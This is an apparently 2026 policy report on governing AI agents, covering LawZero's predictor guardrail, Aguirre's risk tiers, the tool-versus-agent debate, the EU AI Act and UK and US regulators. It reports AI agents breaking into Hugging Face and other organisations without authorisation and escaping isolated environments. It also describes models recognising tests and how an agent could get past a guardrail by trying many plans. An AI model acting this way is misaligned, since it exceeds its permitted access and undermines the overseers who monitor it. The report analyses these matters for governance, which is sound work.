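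A safety argument based on training has an advantage over a safety test. A system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, but it can't change how its developers trained it. An auditor could check whether the developers had ever rewarded it for results.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero is well funded for a research group but, as of late 2026, has not publicly shown a working Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article from November, reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. In September, the Canadian and German governments contributed C$300 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according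 to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

LawZero's published experiments concern existing language models. In one, its researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at a particular sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes blank out activity during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use this ability to tell that it is being trained. That would make the testing dilemma worse, but the experiment doesn't test LawZero's solution to it.

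LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the July paper as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to check them. The most persuasive evidence would come from comparing two models of similar size, one trained LawZero's way and one trained normally. If the first predicted equally well and showed no sign of strategic behaviour, Cohen and colleagues' condition for lifting their ban would look much closer to being met. If it predicted much worse, companies would have little reason to use it even as a monitor.

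### The combination Aguirre would forbid

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that a system is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at mental work). The three properties match the initials of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bengio also includes intelligence, but his other two factors are affordances and goals. Aguirre's version is easier to turn into a rule because it doesn't require anyone to find a goal inside a neural network.

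Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives examples that are strong in just one. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable at one thing. Systems that are strong in two are more useful and riskier. Aguirre claims only that tools aren't inherently unsafe, not that they are safe, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

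He would prohibit any system that takes more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations to train or more than 10²⁰ per second to run. Below those caps, the rules would depend on how many of the three properties are strong:

| Risk tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
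| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus requirements such as controllability and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Also above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

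Under the scheme, governments would therefore ban the systems most likely to lead to runaway superintelligence but manage powerful general systems that already exist, though people often lump the two groups together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were general, worked for days without a person approving each step, and were skilled at hacking. A regulator might well have put them in RT-3, which would have required OpenAI to get its safety and security plan approved before training the model.

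The caps would probably not have affected them. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If 1,200 agents each used such a model to write 100 tokens a second, they would together use about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousandth of the cap. The training cap may restrict models sooner, because the largest will reach 10²⁷ operations by about early 2027 if training compute keeps growing at its recent pace.

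A harder problem is that a developer has to know the tier before training begins, but autonomy depends heavily on what someone later connects to the model. The same weights could be RT-2 in a chat window and RT-3 in an agent scaffold. A cautious regulator would have to put every capable general model in RT-3, so the distinction between tools and agents would make very little difference to how the systems people worry about most are regulated.

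### The dispute about tools since 2012

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for building AI as a tool rather than an agent in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he criticised the institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to follow, change or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the route itself. Karnofsky thought very powerful AI could also stop at displaying its answer, and that people could use such tools to study the risks of agents before building any.

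The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern's first argument is economic. If a person has to read and approve every recommendation, that person soon becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the system. A company that removes this step will tend to outcompete one that keeps it.

He also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the highest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a chemical reaction still works. It can finish in 10 experiments if it chooses each one to halve the remaining range. If it instead receives results for settings drawn at random, it needs about 1,200 of them for an even chance of finding the exact limit. Choosing which calculations to do, or which line of reasoning to pursue, can bring similar gains.

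The market of 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Gwern's economic argument. Chatbots came first, as Karnofsky's view would suggest, but companies soon put the same models in scaffolds and sold them as agents. Aguirre notes that the major AI companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". DeepSeek and the developers of Qwen have since built models specifically for agent work. Like Gwern, Bengio argues that companies have a huge commercial incentive to build systems with agency and long-term planning, because replacing people's jobs takes both.

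The evidence on learning is more mixed. The gold-medal mathematics systems of 2025 show that an extremely capable tool is possible. But many of today's best question-answering systems only look like tools. They learn to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for the result of a long series of choices. This is close to what Gwern had in mind. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) argues that such systems keep behaving after training as if they were still going to be rewarded.

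*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* partly answers the learning argument by arguing that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments. In the temperature example, a short program could always pick the setting whose result the Predictor is least sure about. It would find the limit just as quickly, without anyone training a system to pursue a goal.

Karnofsky's position also still holds where mistakes are serious. Agents at OpenAI still can't finish most of their longer research tasks without a person intervening. Gwern's economic argument applies when companies are free to choose. If the law made agents expensive enough through liability or required approvals, a slower tool might be the better business decision.

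### Putting a loop around the Predictor

A little code could turn the Predictor into an agent, just as it turned the move-grader into a chess player. To recreate the shipping planner from earlier, a program could list a thousand plans, have the Predictor estimate how likely each is to raise the company's market share over twenty years, and carry out the best one:

choose the plan a that maximises P(goal reached | someone carries out a)

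The Predictor still has no goal, but the whole system is a long-term planning agent. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British government's research funding agency ARIA, describes a real loop of about this complexity, called Albert. An "Explorer" uses laboratory tools to make initial observations, a "Theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a "Director" decides which hypothesis to test next and when to stop. Albert's only memory is a log of everything that has happened and a store of accumulated knowledge. The Theorist's job is much like what LawZero wants from Scientist AI, and the rest of Albert acts on the Theorist's proposals.

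LawZero accepts that people will build such loops. It says any agency should be in ordinary code that an auditor can read, with the Predictor checking each action for harm. This is an improvement because a goal written in a program is much easier to find and change than one spread across billions of weights by training. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin, Bengio went further and said the honest predictor could itself become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July paper doesn't prove this, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research.

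An agent could get past the guardrail by proposing plans until one is approved. If the Predictor wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 100,000 of them would get about ten approved. The company could cut the chance of a dangerous approval to about 0.05% by shutting the agent down after five blocked plans, but only if the agent can't practise on a copy of the guardrail first. The Predictor would also block some harmless actions. If it blocked 1% of them, it would interrupt a 1,000-step task about ten times, and the company would be tempted to raise the threshold.

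A person with the Predictor's weights could delete the guardrail. Keep The Future Human concedes that users can usually remove the protections built into powerful tools, and therefore recommends strong restrictions on what developers can release publicly. So a society that built only predictors would still need rules about agents, even if nobody had sold one, because it would have to govern who can have predictors and what they can connect them to.

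### When people act on the answers

Publishing an honest prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 90% chance, depositors withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it announces 5%, they leave their money in and the bank probably survives. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

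A system that cared whether a bank failed could choose its forecast to influence the outcome. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor predict the effects of each possible announcement, and leave the choice between announcements to the scaffold, which applies explicit rules that people have written and can audit. The Predictor then has no reason to prefer a bank failure. But whoever writes the rules has some influence over whether the bank survives, and over every similar forecast. Bengio acknowledges that the wrong people could use very intelligent machines to exercise power even if nobody loses control of the machines.

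Honesty also doesn't stop people from giving up their own judgment. The ministry that approves whatever a chatbot recommends would probably defer even more readily to a system with a proof of its honesty. Keep The Future Human proposes a standard of "meaningful human control" to prevent this. People must be centrally involved and keep the important decisions, and wherever a system acts alone, its developer must give a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and justify it. An inspector could enforce the second requirement, but the first is much harder to enforce because a person can be present for every decision and still approve each one without using their own judgment.

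### If competitors build agents anyway

LawZero's guardrail is partly meant for companies that ignore LawZero's advice, since a company could use it and still keep its agents. In his 2025 talk, Bengio thought it very unlikely that anyone would stop AI from becoming more capable, so he focused on ensuring that capable systems have no harmful intentions.

The guardrail works only if it can predict the consequences of an agent's actions about as well as the agent can, and competition threatens this requirement most. In early 2025, Aguirre estimated that hundreds of billions of dollars a year were being invested in advancing AI, roughly a thousand times what Canada and Germany have given LawZero. Wiblin reports that some critics worry the approach will be less sound in practice and will arrive too late to matter. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps growing at its current rate,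 a one-year delay would mean monitoring agents that can complete tasks about ten times as long.

LawZero might not have to match that spending. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that honesty comes from changing the training objective, so a large developer could in principle apply the method with its own chips and data. It might choose not to, since its competitors could keep rewarding their models for results.

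Aguirre proposes regulating the competition. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Because only a few companies make specialised AI chips, he thinks governments could enforce the compute caps through the supply chain and security features in the chips. Bengio has also called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

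Chip controls could catch a large new training project, but they would do much less about strong agents that developers can already train with far less than 10²⁷ operations, and nothing about the downloadable ones. An independent monitor is a more practical requirement for these agents, and a regulator could demand one without deciding whether the monitored system is a tool or an agent. For now, though, the regulator would have to accept a monitor built from the same kind of model as the agent, because monitors built from a different kind of model aren't ready.

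## How the EU AI Act handles agents

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on leading models, agents had already broken into outside companies. The Act is therefore a good test of how well a law can govern agents when its drafters were mostly thinking about other things.

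### Two tracks and no category for agents

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts CVs, and a model is the component inside it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, explains that the law regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities.

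The Act's rules for AI systems, which came before its rules for models, ban nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Most of the other requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and the administration of justice. Many other systems only have to make clear that they are AI, and some face no requirements.

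Parliament and the member states' governments added the rules for models during the negotiations. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses this risk, but some strong agents run on models below that threshold.

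Neither track has a category for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this a deliberate choice by lawmakers who didn't want to update their definitions whenever the technology changed. The European Commission's FAQ entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the same view. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so both tracks can apply to it.

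### One office assistant and three companies

Suppose a software company in Dublin sells an office assistant built on a leading American developer's model. The assistant reads email, manages calendars, edits spreadsheets and orders supplies. A recruitment firm buys it for its 50 employees.

The assistant is clearly an AI system under the Act, which defines one as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents satisfy every part of this definition. Ordinary chatbots do too, so the definition covers agents but doesn't distinguish them from chatbots.

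Deciding whether the assistant is high-risk is harder. Annex III lists ranking job applicants but not managing a calendar, and the assistant can do both. The classification depends on the assistant's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. For a long time, it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules just by describing a product as a tool for office work.

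The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would mostly prevent this. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft counts those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs. The Dublin company would therefore have to exclude recruitment and the other listed uses in everything it publishes, or accept that its assistant is high-risk.

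Read literally, the draft would also make many general-purpose chatbots high-risk, because their makers advertise them for almost everything. The classification depends on how broadly the provider describes the product, not on whether the product acts or only answers.

The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a decision that someone else makes. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. But a system that recommends a particular candidate has a "decisive role" and isn't exempt, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). This holds even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

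The Dublin company also could not avoid this by using one agent to collect information about applicants and another to rank them. Wilson Sonsini explains that the draft counts the combination as one system if the output of each part influences decisions. This is a sensible way to handle parts that look harmless but become dangerous together, at least when one company has connected them. It would be much harder to apply to agents that find each other on a message board.

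The guidelines are not yet final. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even then, the guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### Who is responsible for the assistant

The American developer is the provider of the model, the Dublin company is the provider of the system, and the recruitment firm is a "deployer", which means that it uses the system under its own authority. Their main duties are as follows, assuming that the model poses systemic risk:

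| Company | Main duties | When they apply | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, inform companies that build on the model | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office |
| Dublin company | Make the assistant disclose that it is AI | Since August 2026 | National authorities |
| Dublin company, if the assistant is high-risk | Manage risks, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it | From December 2027 | National authorities |
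| Recruitment firm, if the assistant is high-risk | Monitor the assistant, keep logs, assign competent people to oversee it | From December 2027 | National authorities |

If the American developer itself sold the assistant, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the system. The regulator would be different even though a customer might not notice any difference between the two products.

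A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the Dublin company has excluded recruitment everywhere it describes the assistant's uses, and the recruitment firm uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway. By changing the intended purpose, the firm has turned the assistant into a high-risk system and taken on the provider's duties, including producing technical documentation for software it didn't write.

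The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, gives firms in this position some help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product into a high-risk system. The exclusion that keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category would therefore probably also excuse the Dublin company from helping. This gives sellers a strong reason to write such exclusions, which can leave the heaviest duties with the company that knows least about how the assistant works.

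The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

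Some assistants will remain exempt from the high-risk rules for longer, because the rules generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. Replacing the model inside an assistant might well count as such a change, and companies do this often, so the exception may matter less for agents than for other software.

One rule specific to agents already applies. Since 2 August 2026, systems that interact directly with people have had to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. Under the Commission's final transparency guidelines, an agent must also disclose whose behalf it is acting on, as Mayer Brown explains. If an agent is reasonably likely to deal with people, even if the provider isn't sure it will, the provider must design it to make this disclosure by default. When the assistant emails a supplier about printer paper, the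 supplier should learn that an AI wrote the message on the recruitment firm's behalf.

### What the model's maker owes

Since the high-risk rules don't yet apply, the American developer has by far the heaviest duties of the three companies. Its model probably exceeds the compute threshold, but a model below the threshold can also count as a systemic risk. Annex XIII lists criteria the European Commission can use to designate such models, and point (e) includes a model's level of autonomy and the tools available to it. The Commission says these "can be decisive".

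That gives the Commission a way to correct errors that result from using the threshold. For instance, it could consider designating DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for its abilities as an agent, even though the model's pre-training fell below the threshold. The criterion is slightly awkward because a model's tools depend on the scaffold. The Dublin company may connect the American developer's model to tools that the developer has never heard of.

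The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the developer's duties in detail. It was published in July 2025 after nine months of work involving more than a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. They also write that a company that follows the Code is presumed to be complying with the Act. The European Parliament's researchers disagree. They say that only official standards can create that presumption, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models. If they are right, a developer could follow the Code and still have to prove that it had complied with the Act.

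Developers that follow the Code must always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For loss of control, they must consider whether a model can evade human oversight and whether it might collude with other AI systems. They must also look for other systemic risks.

The Code requires developers to test a model as people might use it, including with tools and a scaffold. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest having an agent handle customer requests for a long period, then checking whether it starts taking unintended actions as conditions change. Independent evaluators also take part. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty and for improvements in the model's abilities. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold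 the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

This is much closer to what Cohen and colleagues want than anything in the rules for systems. But it applies to every model that poses systemic risk, including one that a company uses only as a chatbot. The EU has in effect chosen stricter rules for all highly capable models over separate rules for agents, so it doesn't have to decide when a model becomes an agent.

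The Code doesn't solve the testing dilemma, because a developer can follow every step and still get a reassuring result from a model that recognises the tests. The Code also leaves many choices to the developer, who selects "appropriate" safeguards and justifies them. It mentions methods for identifying agents and monitoring incidents but doesn't require them, and it doesn't specifically require an emergency stop.

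### Where the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes AI systems have clear boundaries, stable risks and a clear division of responsibility. Their most basic objection is to the idea of a fixed intended purpose. They cite a study in which experts couldn't definitively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act, so the final text and the draft guidelines may settle more of them. But it's still unclear, for example, whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as part of a vocational training institution, which would make the agent high-risk.

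An agent can also become more dangerous while its purpose stays the same. Suppose the recruitment firm gives its assistant an administrator's password so that it can fix calendar problems faster. The assistant can now delete the firm's records, but its classification would not have to change because it is still an office assistant.

Nannini and colleagues illustrate this in a table that matches common kinds of agent with the laws that apply to them. A recruitment agent that ranks applicants is high-risk. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software has only transparency duties under the AI Act, although other EU laws may apply. This difference is reasonable if the aim is to protect people from unfair decisions, which was a large part of the Act's original purpose. But it is nearly the opposite of what preventing loss of control would require, since an agent that can run commands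 has far more opportunity to cause trouble than one that ranks CVs.

High-risk systems must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must state how they measured it. Providers of a program that reads X-rays can compare its answers with the correct ones. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. There may be no correct answer to compare its decisions with. The Act also requires robustness, which suits agents better, but it mostly treats this as resistance to technical faults. An agent can also do its job badly when its software is working properly, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did when it lost money.

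The Act's requirement for human oversight has similar problems. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it in a safe state. But an agent may have no safe state to return to after it has sent an email or paid an invoice. An agent can also act faster than a person can check. If the assistant took 400 actions a day for each of the firm's 50 employees, checking one day's actions at ten seconds each would take a supervisor more than 55 hours. The supervisor would have to check only the riskiest actions, so somebody would first have to decide which those were.

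The provider must also specify what the deployer should do to oversee the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to do it. The recruitment firm would have to assign a competent person to oversee the assistant, monitor it and suspend it if a risk appeared. But the firm might not have to build an approval step for payments, even though it decides what the assistant may pay for.

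This is part of the "many-hands problem". The American developer understands the model but can't see every way customers use it. The Dublin company knows the scaffold but depends on the developer for information about the model, and the Act doesn't specify how detailed that information must be. The recruitment firm controls the permissions but probably understands neither the model nor the scaffold. The payment company may have no duties under the Act, because it provides neither a model nor an AI system. After an accident, investigators would need records from all four to work out what went wrong.

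Some of these objections apply to any complicated software. Companies have long combined other people's components, and product law still holds someone responsible. The harder problem with agents is that their behaviour can change after everyone has signed off on them, which Nannini and colleagues call "behavioral drift". An agent that accumulates memories and adjusts its plans may act differently after six months, and nobody may be able to trace why. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't currently satisfy the Act. If they are right, the Act will effectively, if unintentionally, ban some agents once the high-risk rules apply.

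### The Commission's position

The Commission says the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Act covered them mainly as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). She added that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks. In its official answer on agents, the Commission describes its thinking as "only preliminary" and says it may develop further strategies if necessary. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety.

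The Commission is right that agents fall within the Act's existing definitions, and Gardhouse and colleagues mostly agree. The two sides disagree about whether the Act's duties work once they apply. The disclosure rule for agents supports the Commission's view, because it shows that officials can adapt a general duty to agents without a new legal category. They could do the same for oversight, for instance by advising that a person should approve payments above a certain amount.

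Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act itself, rather than rely on guidelines, to make an agent high-risk because of its permissions. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it without a new law, but it can add only uses, and acting without supervision isn't one.

The Commission also needs enough people to enforce the rules it has. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units with many other tasks. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Pay makes recruitment harder. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, METR offers research engineers $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while the AI Office pays senior technical staff at most about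 $109,000.

### The first enforcement over agents

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, impose fines and require companies to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can make a provider restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions agents and the risk of AI acting outside human control.

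The AI Office had said it preferred to begin with informal discussions. But on 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

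Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the first test of the rules.

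*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Hugging Face attack is a hard case because the rules for models apply to companies that place them on the EU market, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI was using only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part. The Act also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which could cover tests before release, but it is doubtful whether this requirement applies if the company never releases the model. On a narrow reading, a developer could run its most capable agents internally for months without having any obligations to the AI Office for them, whereas California's SB 53 explicitly covers risks from internal use.

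By early December, the AI Office had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that cases could open that month or be delayed until January. A fine could still follow if the AI Office decides that the Act applies. A recall would have little effect on the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's customers never had it.

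## Existing law or rules made for agents

Britain and the United States have no national law comparable to the EU AI Act. Their regulators are applying rules on consumer protection, personal data and negligence, most of which are older than language models. Some officials think these rules are enough for now. Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. Some legal scholars think the underlying theory has to change, because the law of delegation assumes that the delegate is a person.

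Two cases help compare these answers. In the first, which is invented, a personal agent misreads a date and spends $1,800 on a week in Lisbon when the traveller has to be at work. The second is the real break-in at Hugging Face in July.

### Old duties in Britain

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), data protection regulator (ICO) and communications regulator (Ofcom) coordinate their work on agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal agents. They had taken the same line in a March paper. According to JD Supra's summary, *DRCF Paper On The Future Of Agentic AI*, an organisation remains just as responsible for obeying the law however autonomously its agent acts.

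The Lisbon booking would mainly be a matter for the CMA. When Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) explained what consumer law requires of such products. The seller must present the agent in a way that matches how it works and what the contract says. The terms must be fair, with no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Customers must be able to easily control how much the agent does alone, and must know what each setting changes. If the seller had advertised an agent that handles the whole trip, a clause buried in the contract that made the traveller pay for the agent's mistakes might well be unfair.

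The CMA had spent several weeks talking to Meta before the launch, and Meta made its terms fairer as a result. This is a success for existing law, but it depended on Meta telling the CMA about its plans, because consumer law doesn't require companies to seek approval before they launch a product. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter about what it expects of companies that sell agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". He also criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services on people's behalf, where a mistake could be more serious than losing a holiday.

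The ICO is still working out how data protection law applies to agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes the regulator's call for evidence on security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and lawful processing. One open question is who counts as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Suppose the Lisbon agent has been given details of the traveller's peanut allergy so that it can choose restaurants, and it passes them to an airline that sells advertising. The controller might be the company that sold the agent, the airline, or both. The call for evidence is not binding, but the responses will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

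The ICO has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's own AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments in which agents got around protections, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". But the ICO can enforce only data protection law, so it probably could not act if agents took over a company's servers without touching anyone's personal data.

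### Applying is not the same as sufficing

British regulators have a strong case that existing law applies to agents, but they have doubts about whether it protects people well enough. MLex reports in *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) that in April the DRCF said the challenges of agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control. Companies told the DRCF that they wanted rules tied to different levels of autonomy.

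Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* describes a test of British law against four imagined AI assistants. One manages a user's purchases and investments badly. Another seems emotionally attuned but fails to notice that the user's mental health is getting worse. This assistant could do all its damage by talking, so any gap in the law here applies to chatbots too. The results count against the claim that existing law is enough, but they don't support special rules for agents.

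The March paper also shows how quickly a careful description can date. It sorted agents into tiers of autonomy, and agents in the two highest can start and coordinate long pieces of work with minimal human approval. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* notes that those two tiers were "largely theoretical" when the March paper came out. Less than four months later, hundreds of agents at OpenAI were coordinating an attack without any human approval. They were in a test rather than on sale, so the regulators weren't exactly wrong about the market. One of the two tiers is called "collaborator", but in Feng and colleagues' scheme an agent whose user is a collaborator has only the second-lowest level of autonomy, so a company could honestly describe its product as "collaborator level" and mean either.

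The UK Parliament has passed no statute on AI agents, but regulators have published guidance that in practice comes close to new rules. The CMA published guidance on agents earlier in the year. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its expectations for agents in financial services, and covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) applies data protection law to agents that plan, buy and deliver advertising. A company that sells a personal agent now has a lot of agent-specific guidance to read.

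### The Federal Trade Commission and the tool

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also wants to use existing law first. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency shouldn't penalise the maker of a tool with many uses just because other people might use it to deceive. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025.

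Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how Ferguson's emphasis has changed since the Hugging Face attack. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said Congress should consider new laws only if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient. He also objected to companies describing agents as though they were people, which he sees as a way to avoid blame. He said nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

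This works well for the Lisbon booking. The traveller told the agent to book a trip and the company sold it for that purpose, so they can argue about the refund without discussing what the agent is. It works less well for the July attack on Hugging Face, because nobody told the agents to carry it out. A company can still be at fault for keeping a dangerous tool carelessly, but a court or regulator then has to decide how much care was reasonable, and Ferguson's comparison doesn't help with that decision.

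By the end of September, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. It reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents where agents operated outside their isolated environments. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's interest in audit trails to create a standard without a new rule. To defend itself, a company will need records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced.

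US hacking law may not make it a crime for an AI agent to carry out an intrusion that would be a crime if a person did it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. The statute would clearly have been relevant if one of OpenAI's staff had broken into Hugging Face. But the agents that broke in aren't legal persons, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant them to do it.

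### California's suit against OpenAI

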